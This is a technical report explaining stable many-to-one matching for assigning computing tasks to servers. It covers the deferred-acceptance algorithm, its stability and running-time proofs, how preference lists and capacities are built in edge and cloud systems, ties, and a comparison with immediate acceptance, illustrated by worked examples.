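# Assigning tasks to servers by stable matching: the deferred-acceptance procedure and the incentives it creates

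## The assignment problem and the meaning of stability

Stable matching pairs members of two groups when the members of each group rank those of the other. In computing, the groups are tasks, such as running a program or answering a batch of video requests, and the servers that carry them out. Each task goes to at most one server, but a server can take several tasks. The aim is a stable assignment, in which no task and server would both gain by being matched to each other instead.

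*Algorithmic Nuggets in Content Delivery*, by Maggs and Sitaraman, describes a working system of this sort at Akamai, a company that delivers web content for other firms. Akamai sorts internet users into tens of millions of groups by network address and kind of traffic, and assigns the groups to thousands of server clusters. Here the groups are the tasks and the clusters are the servers.

The "preferences" of a task or server are a ranking that somebody writes for it, by hand or by formula. At Akamai, the ranking for each group of users starts with the server clusters predicted to perform best for them. The ranking for each cluster depends on factors such as whether the users' addresses belong to the network that houses the cluster.

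### The model

T is the set of tasks and S is the set of servers. Each server s has a capacity q(s), the largest number of tasks it can hold at once. Defining capacity as a number of tasks treats all tasks as the same size. They rarely are in real workloads, but the basic theory depends on this simplification.

Each task has a preference list, which is a strict ranking of the servers acceptable to it, meaning those it prefers to staying unmatched. Each server likewise has a strict ranking of its acceptable tasks, meaning those it prefers to an empty slot. A strict ranking has no ties, so someone must break any ties before the lists are submitted.

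A many-to-one matching is a function μ from T to S ∪ {∅} that assigns each server s at most q(s) tasks, where q(s) is the server's capacity. If μ(t) = s, task t runs on server s; if μ(t) = ∅, t is unmatched and does not run. Because μ is a function, no task can be assigned to two servers.

Most matchings that satisfy these rules are bad ones, and stability is the test that rules them out. A task t and a server s, not matched together, form a blocking pair if both of the following hold:

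- t prefers s to μ(t), its current assignment (which may be ∅);
- t is acceptable to s, and s either has a free slot or holds some task that it ranks below t.

A matching is stable if it uses only acceptable partners and has no blocking pair. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on matching problems, uses nearly the same conditions for students and colleges. In *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (1985), the economist Alvin Roth simplifies the stability conditions by treating every empty slot as if it held a dummy partner named "unmatched". A server prefers any acceptable task to the dummy, just as it may prefer one real task to another, so a single comparison covers both a free slot and a slot held by a less-preferred task.

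### A blocking pair in a small example

Take two servers, A and B, and three tasks. Server A can hold one task and server B can hold two.

| Participant | Capacity | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | task 1, task 2, task 3 |
| Server B | 2 | task 3, task 2, task 1 |
| Task 1 | – | A, B |
| Task 2 | – | A, B |
| Task 3 | – | B |

Task 3 lists only B. Server A is unacceptable to it, perhaps because A lacks some hardware that the task needs.

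Suppose an operator puts task 2 on server A, and tasks 1 and 3 on server B. Every task has a place and no server is over capacity. But task 1 prefers A to B, and A ranks task 1 above task 2, so task 1 and server A are a blocking pair. Moving task 1 to A displaces task 2, which can take the slot task 1 leaves on B.

The new matching, with task 1 on A and tasks 2 and 3 on B, is stable. Task 2 still prefers A to B, but task 2 and A are not a blocking pair because A prefers task 1. In a stable matching, a task or server may prefer a different partner, but no task and server would both gain by switching to each other.

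A blocking pair can also involve a free slot. If the operator had put task 1 on A and task 3 on B and left task 2 unassigned, then task 2 and server B would form a blocking pair, because B has a free slot and each is acceptable to the other.

### From college admissions to servers

The idea comes from the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, first published in 1962) starts with a college that has room for q students. If the college makes exactly q offers, some applicants will turn it down. If it makes more, it has to guess how many more, without knowing where else the applicants have applied or which college they like best. Gale and Shapley proposed collecting all the rankings and quotas and computing an assignment from them.

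Gale and Shapley needed a criterion for a good assignment, but it is not always possible to give everyone a first choice. In their smallest example, translated to servers, task 1 prefers server A and task 2 prefers server B, while A prefers task 2 and B prefers task 1, so any assignment denies someone a first choice. They therefore required only that an assignment be stable. Suppose applicant α has a place at college A and applicant β has one at college B, but β prefers A to B, and A prefers β to α. Then β could ask A for a transfer, and A could take β and let α go. Gale and Shapley called such an assignment unstable because a college and an applicant can upset it by acting together.

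Their definition compares only applicants who already have places. Read literally, it would count an assignment that leaves everyone unmatched as stable. Later definitions, including the one above, fix this by also considering unmatched tasks and free slots.

To find out whether a stable assignment always exists, Gale and Shapley first considered a special case in which the two sides are equal in number and every quota is one. They admitted that this was unnatural for colleges and described it instead in terms of n men and n women who want to marry, which is why so much of the literature speaks of "stable marriage". They proved that a stable set of marriages exists for any rankings, by giving a procedure that finds one. In this procedure, called deferred acceptance, one side makes offers, and each member of the other side holds the best offer so far and rejects the rest. No match is final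 until the procedure ends. The same procedure works for larger quotas.

The result depends on there being two sides. Gale and Shapley showed this with students choosing roommates, but the same argument applies to servers. Suppose four servers must be paired so that each can take over if its partner fails. Server 1 ranks server 2 first, server 2 ranks server 3 first, server 3 ranks server 1 first, and all three rank server 4 last. Whichever of the three is paired with server 4 prefers both of the others to its partner, and one of those others ranks it first. It forms a blocking pair with that server, so no stable pairing exists.

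Gale and Shapley hoped only that some of their ideas might help with parts of the admissions problem. A similar procedure was already assigning new doctors to American hospitals, as Roth recounts in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007). Hospitals competing for new doctors had hired earlier and earlier, and by 1945 they were signing students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a fixed date, and the hospitals switched to offers that expired almost at once. The medical associations responded by setting up a central clearinghouse, which from 1952 took rankings from both sides and computed the assignment. Roth showed in 1984 that its algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. New York City adopted a version of deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003, and Boston did so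 for its public schools in 2005–06.

The history of medical matching also gives some evidence that stability matters in practice. Regions of the British National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses, each with a different algorithm. The ones that produced unstable matchings largely failed and the regions abandoned them, while the stable ones survived. The regions also differed in other ways, so Roth does not treat this as a clean experiment and points to laboratory studies that tried to isolate the effect of stability.

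In computing, tasks take the place of students or doctors, servers take the place of colleges or hospitals, and capacities take the place of quotas. Xu and Li make this substitution in *Anchor*, a design for placing virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware), with the virtual machines as "students" and the servers as "colleges". Nearly all the theorems in the field concern schools or hospitals, but their proofs don't depend on that, so from here on this report states them in terms of tasks and servers.

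### Preferences over sets of tasks

Each task is assigned to one server, so a ranking of individual servers fully describes its preferences. But a server with capacity two is assigned a set of tasks, and a ranking of individual tasks does not determine a ranking of sets. The same problem arises when matching students to colleges.

The usual remedy is to assume that each server's preferences over sets are responsive, meaning that a set always improves when one of its tasks is swapped for a higher-ranked one or when an empty slot is filled with an acceptable task. In symbols, the first condition is that for any set W of fewer than q(s) tasks and any two tasks t and t′ outside W, the server prefers W ∪ {t} to W ∪ {t′} exactly when it ranks t above t′.

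If a server with capacity two ranks four tasks from 1 (its first choice) to 4, responsiveness determines every comparison between pairs of tasks except one. It puts {1,2} above {1,3}, {1,3} above both {1,4} and {2,3}, both of those above {2,4}, and {2,4} above {3,4}. As Roth pointed out, it leaves open whether {1,4} ranks above {2,3}. If the server's owner earns 10, 6, 5 and 2 units from the four tasks, {1,4} brings in 12 units and {2,3} brings in 11. If the earnings are instead 10, 8, 7 and 2, {1,4} still brings in 12 but {2,3} brings in 15. The ranking of single tasks is the same in both cases, and both sets of preferences are responsive.

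The standard argument in the early 1980s was that a college with q places could be replaced by q copies of itself, each with one place and the same ranking of students. This turns college admissions into the marriage problem, so theorems about marriage should carry over. The argument misled several people who knew the subject well. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor sketched a proof along these lines, Lester Dubins and David Freedman made a similar claim, and Roth counted an "incautious comment" of his own among the mistakes.

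Under responsive preferences, the stable matchings of the original problem correspond one to one with those of the copied problem. But the copies' preferences don't show whether the server as a whole prefers one set of tasks to another. Any theorem that depends on such comparisons may therefore fail for servers with more than one slot. Roth showed that two of these theorems do fail, including one about whether truthful reporting is in a participant's interest.

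The definition of a blocking pair uses only rankings of single tasks, so an operator can find and check a stable matching without asking how a server ranks sets. The unresolved comparison between 14 and 23 starts to matter when someone asks whether a server could have done better.

Responsiveness is an assumption about the workload. *Rawlsian many-to-one matching with non-linear utility* (2025) notes that it guarantees a stable matching but does not always hold in practice. It could fail on a server if two highly ranked tasks compete for the same memory and run badly together, because replacing a lower-ranked task with a higher-ranked one could then make the set worse.

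### One owner or many

What a blocking pair means in practice depends on who owns the tasks and the servers.

In the simplest setting, one operator owns everything. In *Computation-Efficient Aerial-Marine Integrated Networks for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lin and Ye (2026) design such a network for emergencies at sea. Surveillance drones send computing tasks to servers on autonomous ships and a high-altitude platform, and the whole system has one goal, which is to keep a weighted sum of completion time and energy use low. Formulas determine how each side ranks the other. For example, a drone ranks servers by radio channel quality and spare computing power.

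When the operator chooses the rankings, tasks and servers cannot leave their assignments or misreport their preferences. A blocking pair therefore shows only that the assignment departs from those rankings, and it does not threaten to undo the assignment. Whether the departure is a fault depends on how good the rankings are. The definition of stability does not include time or energy, so a stable matching keeps total time or energy low only to the extent that the rankings reflect it.

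When tasks and servers belong to separate parties, either side can refuse a bad deal. *Prediction-Driven Contract Matching with Controlled Overbooking for Cloud–Edge DDoS Scrubbing Markets* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which businesses buy protection against floods of hostile traffic. The businesses have budgets, the operators of the filtering servers have costs, and each pair bargains over a price. A blocking pair in this market is a customer and a supplier with a reason to drop their current partners and sign with each other. Xu and Li likewise treat cloud computing clients and operators as self-interested parties who must find the outcome acceptable.

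An assignment is stable if no task or server would do better by leaving it, and no task and server would both do better by matching with each other instead. Roth observed that with responsive preferences, no group of tasks and servers in a stable assignment, however large, can rematch among themselves so that some gain and none lose.

A procedure has only the reported lists to work with, so a false report can hide a blocking pair. In the example, the owner of server A might report task 2 above task 1. The faulty assignment, with task 2 on A and tasks 1 and 3 on B, would then pass every check, even though task 1 and server A still block it under the true rankings.

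Owners may have good reason to misreport. Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, study a market in which anyone from a data centre to the owner of a single device can sell computing time. They list false reports of capacity and cost among the market's obstacles. The market uses prices instead of preference lists, but it has the same problem with misreporting. They found that sellers could profit by overstating their costs under the allocation rule that was best for overall welfare.

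Some systems fall between the two settings. New York's schools take an active part in matching and have interests of their own, whereas Boston's schools are passive and the families choose. Akamai runs its own assignment, but the contract terms under which it deployed a cluster help determine which users come first in that cluster's ranking.

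## Setting capacities and building the preference lists

An operator who ranks by formula usually scores every task-server pair twice, once for the task and once for the server, then sorts the scores to get the preference lists. The score for the task typically depends on predicted delay, price or energy use, and the score for the server on revenue, energy cost or, as at Akamai, location and contract terms.

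*Energy-delay-cost Tradeoff for Task Offloading in Imbalanced Edge Cloud Based Computing* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple formula of this kind for mobile devices that send work to nearby servers. Each route from a device through a wireless access point to a server has a score of αt + βe + γδ, where t is the delay, e is the energy used and δ is the cost of reaching that server from that access point. Because δ can include payments under contracts between network operators and cloud providers, the same server may cost more to reach through one access point than through another. Each user has their own weights α, β and γ. Listing the servers from lowest score to highest gives a ranking for each task.

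### How BARGAIN-MATCH scores each pair

*BARGAIN-MATCH* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assigns computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers or a remote cloud server. The simulation has 100 vehicles and 30 roadside servers on a 10-kilometre road. Each task has a stated input size, result size, amount of computing needed per bit, and longest tolerable delay. A central controller uses these data to build new preference lists in every round.

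The controller first predicts how much computing power each server would provide for each task, and at what price. The lowest possible price just covers the server's energy cost, and the highest leaves the vehicle with no gain. A bargaining model sets the price between these limits. Both sides lose by waiting. In the model, the vehicle's impatience increases with the share of the deadline spent uploading, and the server's with the share spent computing.

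With these predictions the controller computes two scores. The task's score for a server is

w × log(1 + D − d) / log(1 + D) − (1 − w) × payment / budget

where D is the deadline, d is the predicted delay and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the vehicle puts on speed. The fraction with the logarithms measures satisfaction. It equals 1 for an instant result and 0 for one that arrives exactly at the deadline. The server's score for the task is a weighted difference too: the payment as a share of the most the server could charge, minus the energy as a share of its energy limit. The controller then sorts both sets of scores from highest to lowest.

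Suppose a task has a deadline of 3 seconds and a budget of $20. Server A would finish it in 1 second for $10, and server B in 2 seconds for $2. If w is 0.5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.20, so B comes first. If w is 0.8, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.38, so A comes first.

Under the formula, a tighter deadline lowers satisfaction for a given delay. A 1-second delay scores 0.79 against a 3-second deadline but only 0.44 against a 1.5-second deadline. The price ceiling is proportional to satisfaction, so a vehicle with a tighter deadline will pay less for the same service. The server's score has no separate term for urgency, so an operator who wants urgent tasks to come first would have to add one.

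In simulation, BARGAIN-MATCH achieved a higher total utility than systems that ran every task on its own vehicle, used the nearest server or sent everything to the cloud. The higher utility is weak evidence for the ranking formulas, because total utility is the sum of the same scores that the system sorts by. BARGAIN-MATCH also completed a larger share of tasks, with a lower average delay. But the other systems differed in pricing and matching as well as in ranking, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the lists contributed.

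### Simpler formulas

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Computing Resource Allocation and Task Offloading in Vehicular Fog Computing Systems*, leave price out of the preference lists. Each task ranks servers by total delay, shortest first, and each server ranks tasks by the energy it would use to run them, lowest first. Some of the servers are other vehicles with spare computing power, and a separate contract sets how much their owners are paid. Because each list uses a single criterion, nobody has to choose weights, but a task always ranks a slightly faster server above a much cheaper one.

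*Hierarchical Online Optimization Approach for IRS-enabled Low-altitude MEC in Vehicular Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has two servers, one on a drone and one at a base station. A task's score for a server is −(wL/R + (1 − w)pL/R), where L is the amount of data, R is the upload rate to that server, p is the vehicle's transmission power and w sets the weight of upload delay relative to transmission energy. Because w, L and p are the same for both servers, the task always prefers the server with the faster link, whatever the value of w. Computation time does not affect the ranking.

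Both servers rank tasks by size times computing per bit, smallest first, so their rankings are identical. The heaviest tasks come last on both lists and are the most likely to run on their own vehicles, although they may be the ones that most need a server.

A single operator can use the same score to build both sides' preference lists. *Islands of Stability* (2026) matches language models to tasks this way, using a shared measure of compatibility. If no two scores are equal, only one stable matching exists. The task and server with the highest score are each other's first choice, so every stable matching must pair them. The same argument then applies to the remaining tasks and slots.

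### Turning hardware into slots

Deferred acceptance needs a whole number of slots for each server. BARGAIN-MATCH uses processor cores as slots. Each core runs at most one task at a time, so a server's capacity in a given round is its number of idle cores. Each simulated roadside server has between two and eight cores. A limit on total computing speed can force a server to hold fewer tasks than its idle cores would allow.

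Another resource can run out before cores do. In the network that Jiang and colleagues model, an access point supports only as many connections as it has radio channels, and the servers behind it have their own computing limits. When a server has several limits, the safe number of slots is the smallest that any of them allows. A server with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, whose tasks need one core and at most 6 gigabytes each, has 10 slots. If most tasks need only 3 gigabytes, ten tasks will usually leave about half of the memory idle. Basing the number of slots on a typical task uses more of the server's capacity but risks overloading it.

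What occupies a slot also matters. In their sea-rescue network, Wang and colleagues assume all tasks are the same size, and they cap the number of drones each server can take. But each drone brings a random number of tasks, so two drones can each take one slot but bring very different loads.

An operator with spare hardware may want to add slots where they would let the most tasks run. *Capacity Variation in the Many-to-one Stable Matching* (2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some distribution of the extra slots allows a stable matching of a given size. This means that no known method is fast on every instance.

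### Which partners to list

A task's deadline is a natural test of whether a server is acceptable. In *Strategic Task Offloading for Delay-Sensitive IoT Applications* (2025), a user keeps a task on their own device if sending it to a server would make it miss its deadline. Another possible cutoff is a score of zero. In BARGAIN-MATCH, a vehicle and a server agree on a price only if both scores are positive, although the preference lists include every server.

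A stricter cutoff can leave tasks unmatched. Delorme, García and colleagues (2018), in *Mathematical models for stable matching problems with ties and incomplete lists*, give an example from their work with Coram, a British charity that pairs children with adoptive families. Here it is with tasks and one-slot servers, where both sides rank by the same score:

| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
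| Task 1 | 95 | 85 | 80 |
| Task 2 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Task 3 | 80 | 45 | 75 |

With no cutoff, the stable matching with the highest total score puts task 1 on B, task 2 on A and task 3 on C. If the operator rejects every pair that scores below 80, task 3 can run only on A. Tasks 1 and 2 both rank A first, and A prefers either of them to task 3, so task 3 goes unmatched in every stable matching and one server stays empty. Coram wanted a cutoff because a poor placement may not last. For a computing task, a cutoff makes sense only if running on the owner's device, or not running at all, is better than running on a server that scores 75.

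Long lists take work to build. With 100 tasks and 31 servers, including the cloud, BARGAIN-MATCH must predict the outcome of 3,100 bargains in a round. Short lists avoid much of this work, but a task can then go unmatched because its few listed servers are full, even if others have free slots. Short lists are common in medical matching. Delorme and colleagues note that until 2009 every doctor in Scotland's allocation scheme listed six places.

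A fallback server at the end of the list reduces the risk. The cloud fills this role in many systems, but Sun and colleagues let each task rank it like any other server. Their cloud has 30 gigahertz of computing power, against 2 to 10 for a roadside server, but sending it a megabyte takes about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds between roadside servers. Deadlines range from 0.1 to 5 seconds, so the cloud could suit a heavy task with a loose deadline but be too slow for an urgent one. It also has a limited number of cores, so it can reject tasks.

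The user's own device is a more dependable fallback. *Online Collaborative Resource Allocation and Task Offloading for Multi-access Edge Computing* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats local processing as one extra "server" with room for every device's task. Tasks rank their options by how much energy the device would use, so a task prefers local processing whenever uploading would use more energy than computing locally. Any server it ranks below local processing is in effect unacceptable. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, require every task to go to a server, and they note that their problem may then have no solution because capacity is limited.

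### Ties

Scores often tie. Two identical machines in the same rack may give a task the same delay, and rounding produces more ties. According to *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes* (2025), the British Medical Training Application Service allocated medical posts from score-based lists with many ties.

The simplest way to handle ties is to break them arbitrarily, and the resulting matching is always stable. A task and a server block a matching only if both would strictly prefer to be matched with each other. Breaking ties preserves strict preferences, so any pair that blocked the matching under the original lists would also block it under the tie-broken lists, and deferred acceptance leaves no such pair.

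When a server ranks tasks equally, how the operator breaks the tie can change how many tasks run. Suppose servers A and B have one slot each. Task 1 lists A and then B, task 2 lists only A, and A ranks the two tasks equally. If the operator favours task 1, task 1 goes to A, task 2 goes unmatched and B stays empty. If the operator favours task 2, task 2 goes to A and task 1 goes to B. Both matchings are stable under the original lists, but the second places twice as many tasks.

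Any stable matching places at least half as many tasks as the largest possible matching. If a stable matching leaves out a task that the largest one places, the server that would have taken it must already be full. There are at least as many of these full slots as tasks left out, which gives the bound.

*Approximating Stable Matchings with Ties of Bounded Size* (2020) notes that stable matchings can differ in how many tasks they place only when preference lists both contain ties and omit some partners. An operator who rounds scores, which can create ties, and also shortens the lists therefore makes such differences possible, though neither step would do so alone.

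Finding the stable matching that places the most tasks is then NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every instance would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known ones. Delorme and colleagues report that this holds even if only one side has ties and each tie has two members and comes at the end of a list. It also holds when both sides rank by one shared score.

The best general guarantee for a fast approximate method is 3/2, which means it places at least two-thirds of the maximum number of tasks. *Maximum Stable Matching with Matroids and Partial Orders* (2022) confirms that this guarantee extends to servers with several slots. For one-slot servers and ties of at most L members, *Approximating Stable Matchings with Ties of Bounded Size* improves the factor to (3L − 2)/(2L − 1). For ties of two, this is 4/3, or at least three-quarters of the maximum. *On the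 approximability of the stable matching problem with ties* (2018) explains that no fast method can do better for ties of two if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption about hard problems, is true.

Exact solutions can often be computed too. Delorme and colleagues used integer programming, a technique for optimising whole-number decisions, and cut the average time for real Scottish medical data from 144 seconds to 3. They also solved 81 of 90 artificial cases with about 7,500 doctors each. That is fast enough for a yearly allocation, but probably too slow for a scheduler whose tasks have deadlines of a few seconds or less. Such a scheduler would do better to keep the ties and use an approximate method than to break them at random.

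### What the owners report

In these systems, the operator's software computes the preference lists from data that owners or their devices supply, such as deadlines and sizes. Nobody submits a ranking, so a dishonest owner has to falsify some of that data.

The earlier task with a 3-second deadline ranks server B above server A when w is 0.5. If its owner falsely declares a deadline of 2.1 seconds and the payments stay the same, A scores 0.08 and B scores −0.01, so the task ranks A above B. In BARGAIN-MATCH, the false deadline would also enter the price calculation, so it could move the task up or down the servers' lists too.

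Other inputs affect only one side's preference lists. Under the formulas of Wang, Sun and colleagues, an owner who declares half a task's true size can move it up both servers' lists, but the task's ranking of the servers stays the same because size cancels out. The owner cannot change that ranking without changing the upload rate, which the network can measure independently.

The operator can check a task's input size once the data arrive, but the owner may be the only one who knows the deadline, the budget and the weight on speed. Servers also have private information. Sun, Chen and colleagues warn that vehicles offering spare computing power may misstate how much they have, and they design their contracts so that reporting truthfully is in the vehicles' interest.

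## Running deferred acceptance and checking the result

Once the operator has fixed the capacities and preference lists, deferred acceptance needs no further judgement. Either side can make the offers; here, the tasks apply to the servers.

Each task applies to the first server on its list. Each server holds the best acceptable tasks that have applied, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Every rejected task then applies to the next server on its list, and the servers compare the new applicants with the tasks they already hold and again keep the best. A task can therefore lose its slot to a later applicant. The assignments become final when every task either has a slot or has been rejected by every server on its list.

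The pseudocode below handles one application at a time:

```
for each task t:      next[t] ← 1
for each server s:    held[s] ← empty
waiting ← all tasks

while waiting is not empty:
    take any task t out of waiting
    if next[t] > length of t's list:
        leave t unmatched
    else:
        s ← server at position next[t] on t's list
        next[t] ← next[t] + 1
        if t is not on s's list:
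            put t back in waiting
        else:
            add t to held[s]
            if held[s] has more than q(s) tasks:
                move the task s ranks lowest from held[s] to waiting
```

The counter next[t] records how far task t has gone down its list, and it never decreases. Gale and Shapley needed no acceptability test because they barred students from applying to any college that would never admit them.

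### A worked example

Three servers have five slots between them, and six tasks want a place.

| Participant | Capacity | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | t5, t1, t3, t4, t2, t6 |
| Server B | 2 | t2, t4, t6, t1, t5, t3 |
| Server C | 1 | t3, t6, t2, t1, t4, t5 |
| Task t1 | – | A, B, C |
| Task t2 | – | A, B, C |
| Task t3 | – | A, C, B |
| Task t4 | – | B, A, C |
| Task t5 | – | B, A, C |
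| Task t6 | – | B, C, A |

In the run below, all tasks without a slot apply at the same time in each round.

| Round | Applications | A holds | B holds | C holds | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1, t2, t3 to A; t4, t5, t6 to B | t1, t3 | t4, t6 | – | t2 by A; t5 by B |
| 2 | t5 to A; t2 to B | t5, t1 | t2, t4 | – | t3 by A; t6 by B |
| 3 | t3, t6 to C | t5, t1 | t2, t4 | t3 | t6 by C |
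| 4 | t6 to A | t5, t1 | t2, t4 | t3 | t6 by A |

After four rounds and 11 applications, A has t1 and t5, B has t2 and t4, C has t3, and t6 is unmatched.

Two tasks held a slot and then lost it. Server A held t3 after round 1 but dropped it in round 2 when t5 applied. Server B did the same to t6 when t2 applied. Task t3 got a slot on C, its second choice. Task t6 lost to t3 at C, then applied to A, which ranks it last.

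### Why the procedure ends

The proof that the procedure ends uses no property of the servers. Each task's counter only moves forward, so no task applies to the same server twice. The number of applications therefore cannot exceed the combined length of the tasks' lists, which is 18 in the example. Each pass through the loop either uses one of these possible applications or retires a task that has none left, so the loop must stop.

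### Why the result is stable

Every match is between acceptable partners, because tasks apply only to servers on their own lists and servers reject tasks that are not on theirs. We still need to show that there is no blocking pair.

Suppose task t prefers server s to its final assignment, and t is acceptable to s. The proof that t and s do not form a blocking pair has three steps.

1. Task t applied to s, and s rejected it, either at once or after holding it for a while. This follows from the way tasks apply, in order from the top of their lists. It uses no property of the server.
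2. When s rejected t, it was full of tasks it ranks above t. This step uses the rule that a server rejects an acceptable task only when it has more tasks than slots, and then rejects the one it ranks lowest.
3. At the end, s is still full of tasks it ranks above t. This step uses the fact that a server's holdings only improve: it gives up a task only in exchange for one it ranks higher, so it never reopens a slot or accepts a worse task.

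In the example, t2 prefers A to its final place on B. Server A rejected t2 in round 1 in favor of t1 and t3, and later replaced t3 with t5, which it ranks higher. A therefore ranks both of its final tasks above t2 and would not replace either with t2.

In *Two-Sided Markets*, Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani base their proof on the same observation about improving holdings. They start with one-slot servers, then extend the result to larger capacities by splitting each server into one-slot copies. The direct proof above needs no copies, but it assumes that each task takes exactly one slot and that a server's ranking stays fixed during the run. For example, steps 2 and 3 can fail if tasks differ in size.

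### Why the order of applications does not matter

The pseudocode takes "any" waiting task, whereas the worked example moves in rounds. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, describe the one-at-a-time version with universities lined up in a room and students waiting in the hall. Any student in the hall may go in next and apply. A university with two applicants keeps the one it prefers and sends the other back to the hall. They proved that every order leads to the same assignment.

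Suppose the tasks in the example enter in the order t6, t5, t4, t3, t2, t1, and each rejected task immediately applies again. Server B holds t5 for a time and C holds t6, neither of which happened in the earlier run. Four applications push a task out of a slot it already had, compared with two before. But the run still takes 11 applications and ends with the same assignment.

Dubins and Freedman derive this from the fact that each task always gets its best stable assignment, which the next section covers. There is also a direct proof that works for any capacities.

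Suppose that, in two complete runs on the same lists, some rejection in run 1 never happens in run 2. Let the earliest such rejection be server s rejecting task t. At that moment s holds q(s) tasks that it ranks above t. Each of those tasks, like t, applied to s only after every server higher on its own list had rejected it. Those rejections happened earlier in run 1, so by assumption they also happen in run 2, and all of these tasks, including t, must apply to s in run 2.

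A server always holds the best tasks that have applied to it so far, up to its capacity. In run 2, s receives applications from t and from at least q(s) tasks it ranks higher, so it must reject t, which contradicts the assumption. (If t is unacceptable to s, then s rejects it in both runs.) Every rejection in run 1 therefore also happens in run 2, and the same argument with the runs swapped proves the converse.

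Each task ends up with the highest-ranked server on its list that did not reject it, so both runs give the same assignment. Both runs also take the same number of applications, because each task works down its list to the same point.

An operator can therefore process tasks in whatever order suits the software. A task does no worse by arriving later, as long as it arrives before the run ends.

### Running time

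Let L be the number of task-server pairs in which each finds the other acceptable. In *The Hospitals / Residents Problem*, Manlove gives the running time as O(L), so it grows at most in proportion to L. Since there are at most L applications between acceptable partners, each must take constant time on average. The difficult part is quickly finding a full server's lowest-ranked task, and the new lowest after each replacement.

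In *Popular Matchings with Multiple Partners*, Brandl and Kavitha (2016) describe a data structure that does this. Each server has an array of its acceptable tasks in order of preference, a flag on each task it currently holds, and a pointer to the lowest-ranked task it holds. In each task's list, the entry for a server includes the task's rank at that server, so the program never has to search for that rank.

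When a task applies to a full server, the program compares the task's rank with the pointer. If the task ranks lower, the server rejects it after that comparison. If it ranks higher, the program sets the new task's flag, clears the flag at the pointer, and moves the pointer towards the top of the array until it reaches the next set flag. In the example, A's pointer is at position 3 (t3) after round 1. When t5 applies, the program flags position 1, clears position 3 and moves the pointer to position 2 (t1). When t6 applies in round 4, its rank of 6 is worse than 2, so A rejects it at once.

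One replacement may move the pointer past many entries, but a full server's holdings only improve, so the pointer never moves back down and passes each entry at most once over the whole run. The total work for all servers is therefore at most proportional to L. Keeping each server's tasks in a heap, a standard structure for finding the smallest or largest item, is easier to program but multiplies the work per application by about log q(s).

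Storing ranks inside the tasks' lists also saves memory when lists are short. With a million tasks and 1,000 servers, a full table of ranks has a billion entries, while lists of 20 servers per task have 20 million in total. When the operator builds the lists from scores, sorting them can take longer than the matching itself.

Manlove's version of the algorithm also skips applications that are certain to be rejected. Once a server is full, the program deletes that server from the list of every task the server ranks below the lowest-ranked task it holds. In the example, t6 would then not apply to A.

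With n tasks, n one-slot servers and complete lists, the procedure stops when the last server gets its first application. Each of the other n − 1 servers can receive at most n applications, so the total is at most n(n − 1) + 1. Wayne's *Stable Matching* (2005) gives an example with n = 5 that reaches this limit. The first round uses n applications and every later round uses at least one, so there are at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is Gale and Shapley's limit. One of their examples, with n = 4, takes the maximum of ten rounds.

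Typical cases can be much faster than the worst case. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, simulated markets with 10,000 students, 10,000 one-place schools and random preferences. Under deferred acceptance, the average student made 9.74 applications, for a total of about 97,000, compared with a worst case of nearly 100 million. The average per student grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of students.

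But task preferences are rarely random. If every task ranks the servers in the same order, one task gets its first choice, another its second, and so on, so the procedure takes about 50 million applications for n = 10,000. Scores based on server speed make the rankings more alike, because a fast server is fast for every task. The procedure's running time matters most to systems that redo the assignment often. Wayne says content delivery networks aim to assign billions of users to servers every 10 seconds.

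### Immediate acceptance

A simpler scheduler would make each acceptance final immediately. In this procedure, called immediate acceptance or the Boston mechanism, tasks still apply in rounds and each server accepts the best applicants in each round. But a server can never drop a task it has accepted, so once it is full it rejects every later applicant. Boston assigned school places this way until it switched to deferred acceptance.

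In round 1 of the example, A again takes t1 and t3, and B takes t4 and t6. In round 2, t5 applies to A and t2 applies to B. Both servers are full, so both applications fail, even though t5 is ranked first by A and t2 is ranked first by B. In round 3, both tasks apply to C, which takes t2. Task t5 has no servers left to apply to and goes unmatched.

This assignment has two blocking pairs. Task t2 prefers B to C, and B ranks t2 above t4 and t6. Task t5 prefers A to being unmatched, and A ranks t5 above t1 and t3. The stability proof fails at step 2 because a full server now rejects tasks it ranks above the ones it holds.

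Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) explain in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that immediate acceptance in effect rewrites the schools' priorities. A student who ranks a school first goes ahead of every student who ranks it second, and the school's own priority order only decides between students who gave it the same rank. Here, A takes t3 over t5 because t3 listed A first. A task can therefore lose a place by listing its true first choice first. The later section on truthful reports discusses this problem.

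The order in which tasks apply also matters. Ortega notes that under immediate acceptance, no student may apply a second time until everyone still active in the round has applied once. If the servers instead accept tasks one by one as they arrive, from t1 to t6, A takes t1 and t2, B takes t4 and t5, C takes t3, and t6 goes unmatched. In the reverse order, t1 goes unmatched instead. A first-come, first-served scheduler works this way, so its result depends on arrival times as well as rankings.

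In the example, immediate acceptance has the advantage of giving four tasks their first choice, while deferred acceptance gives only two. With truthful lists, its result is also Pareto efficient for the tasks, which means that no other assignment would improve the outcome for some of them without making it worse for others. Deferred acceptance doesn't guarantee this. If t2 and t5 exchanged places in the deferred-acceptance result, each would get its first choice and no other task's assignment would change. But t3 would then form a blocking pair with A, and t6 with B.

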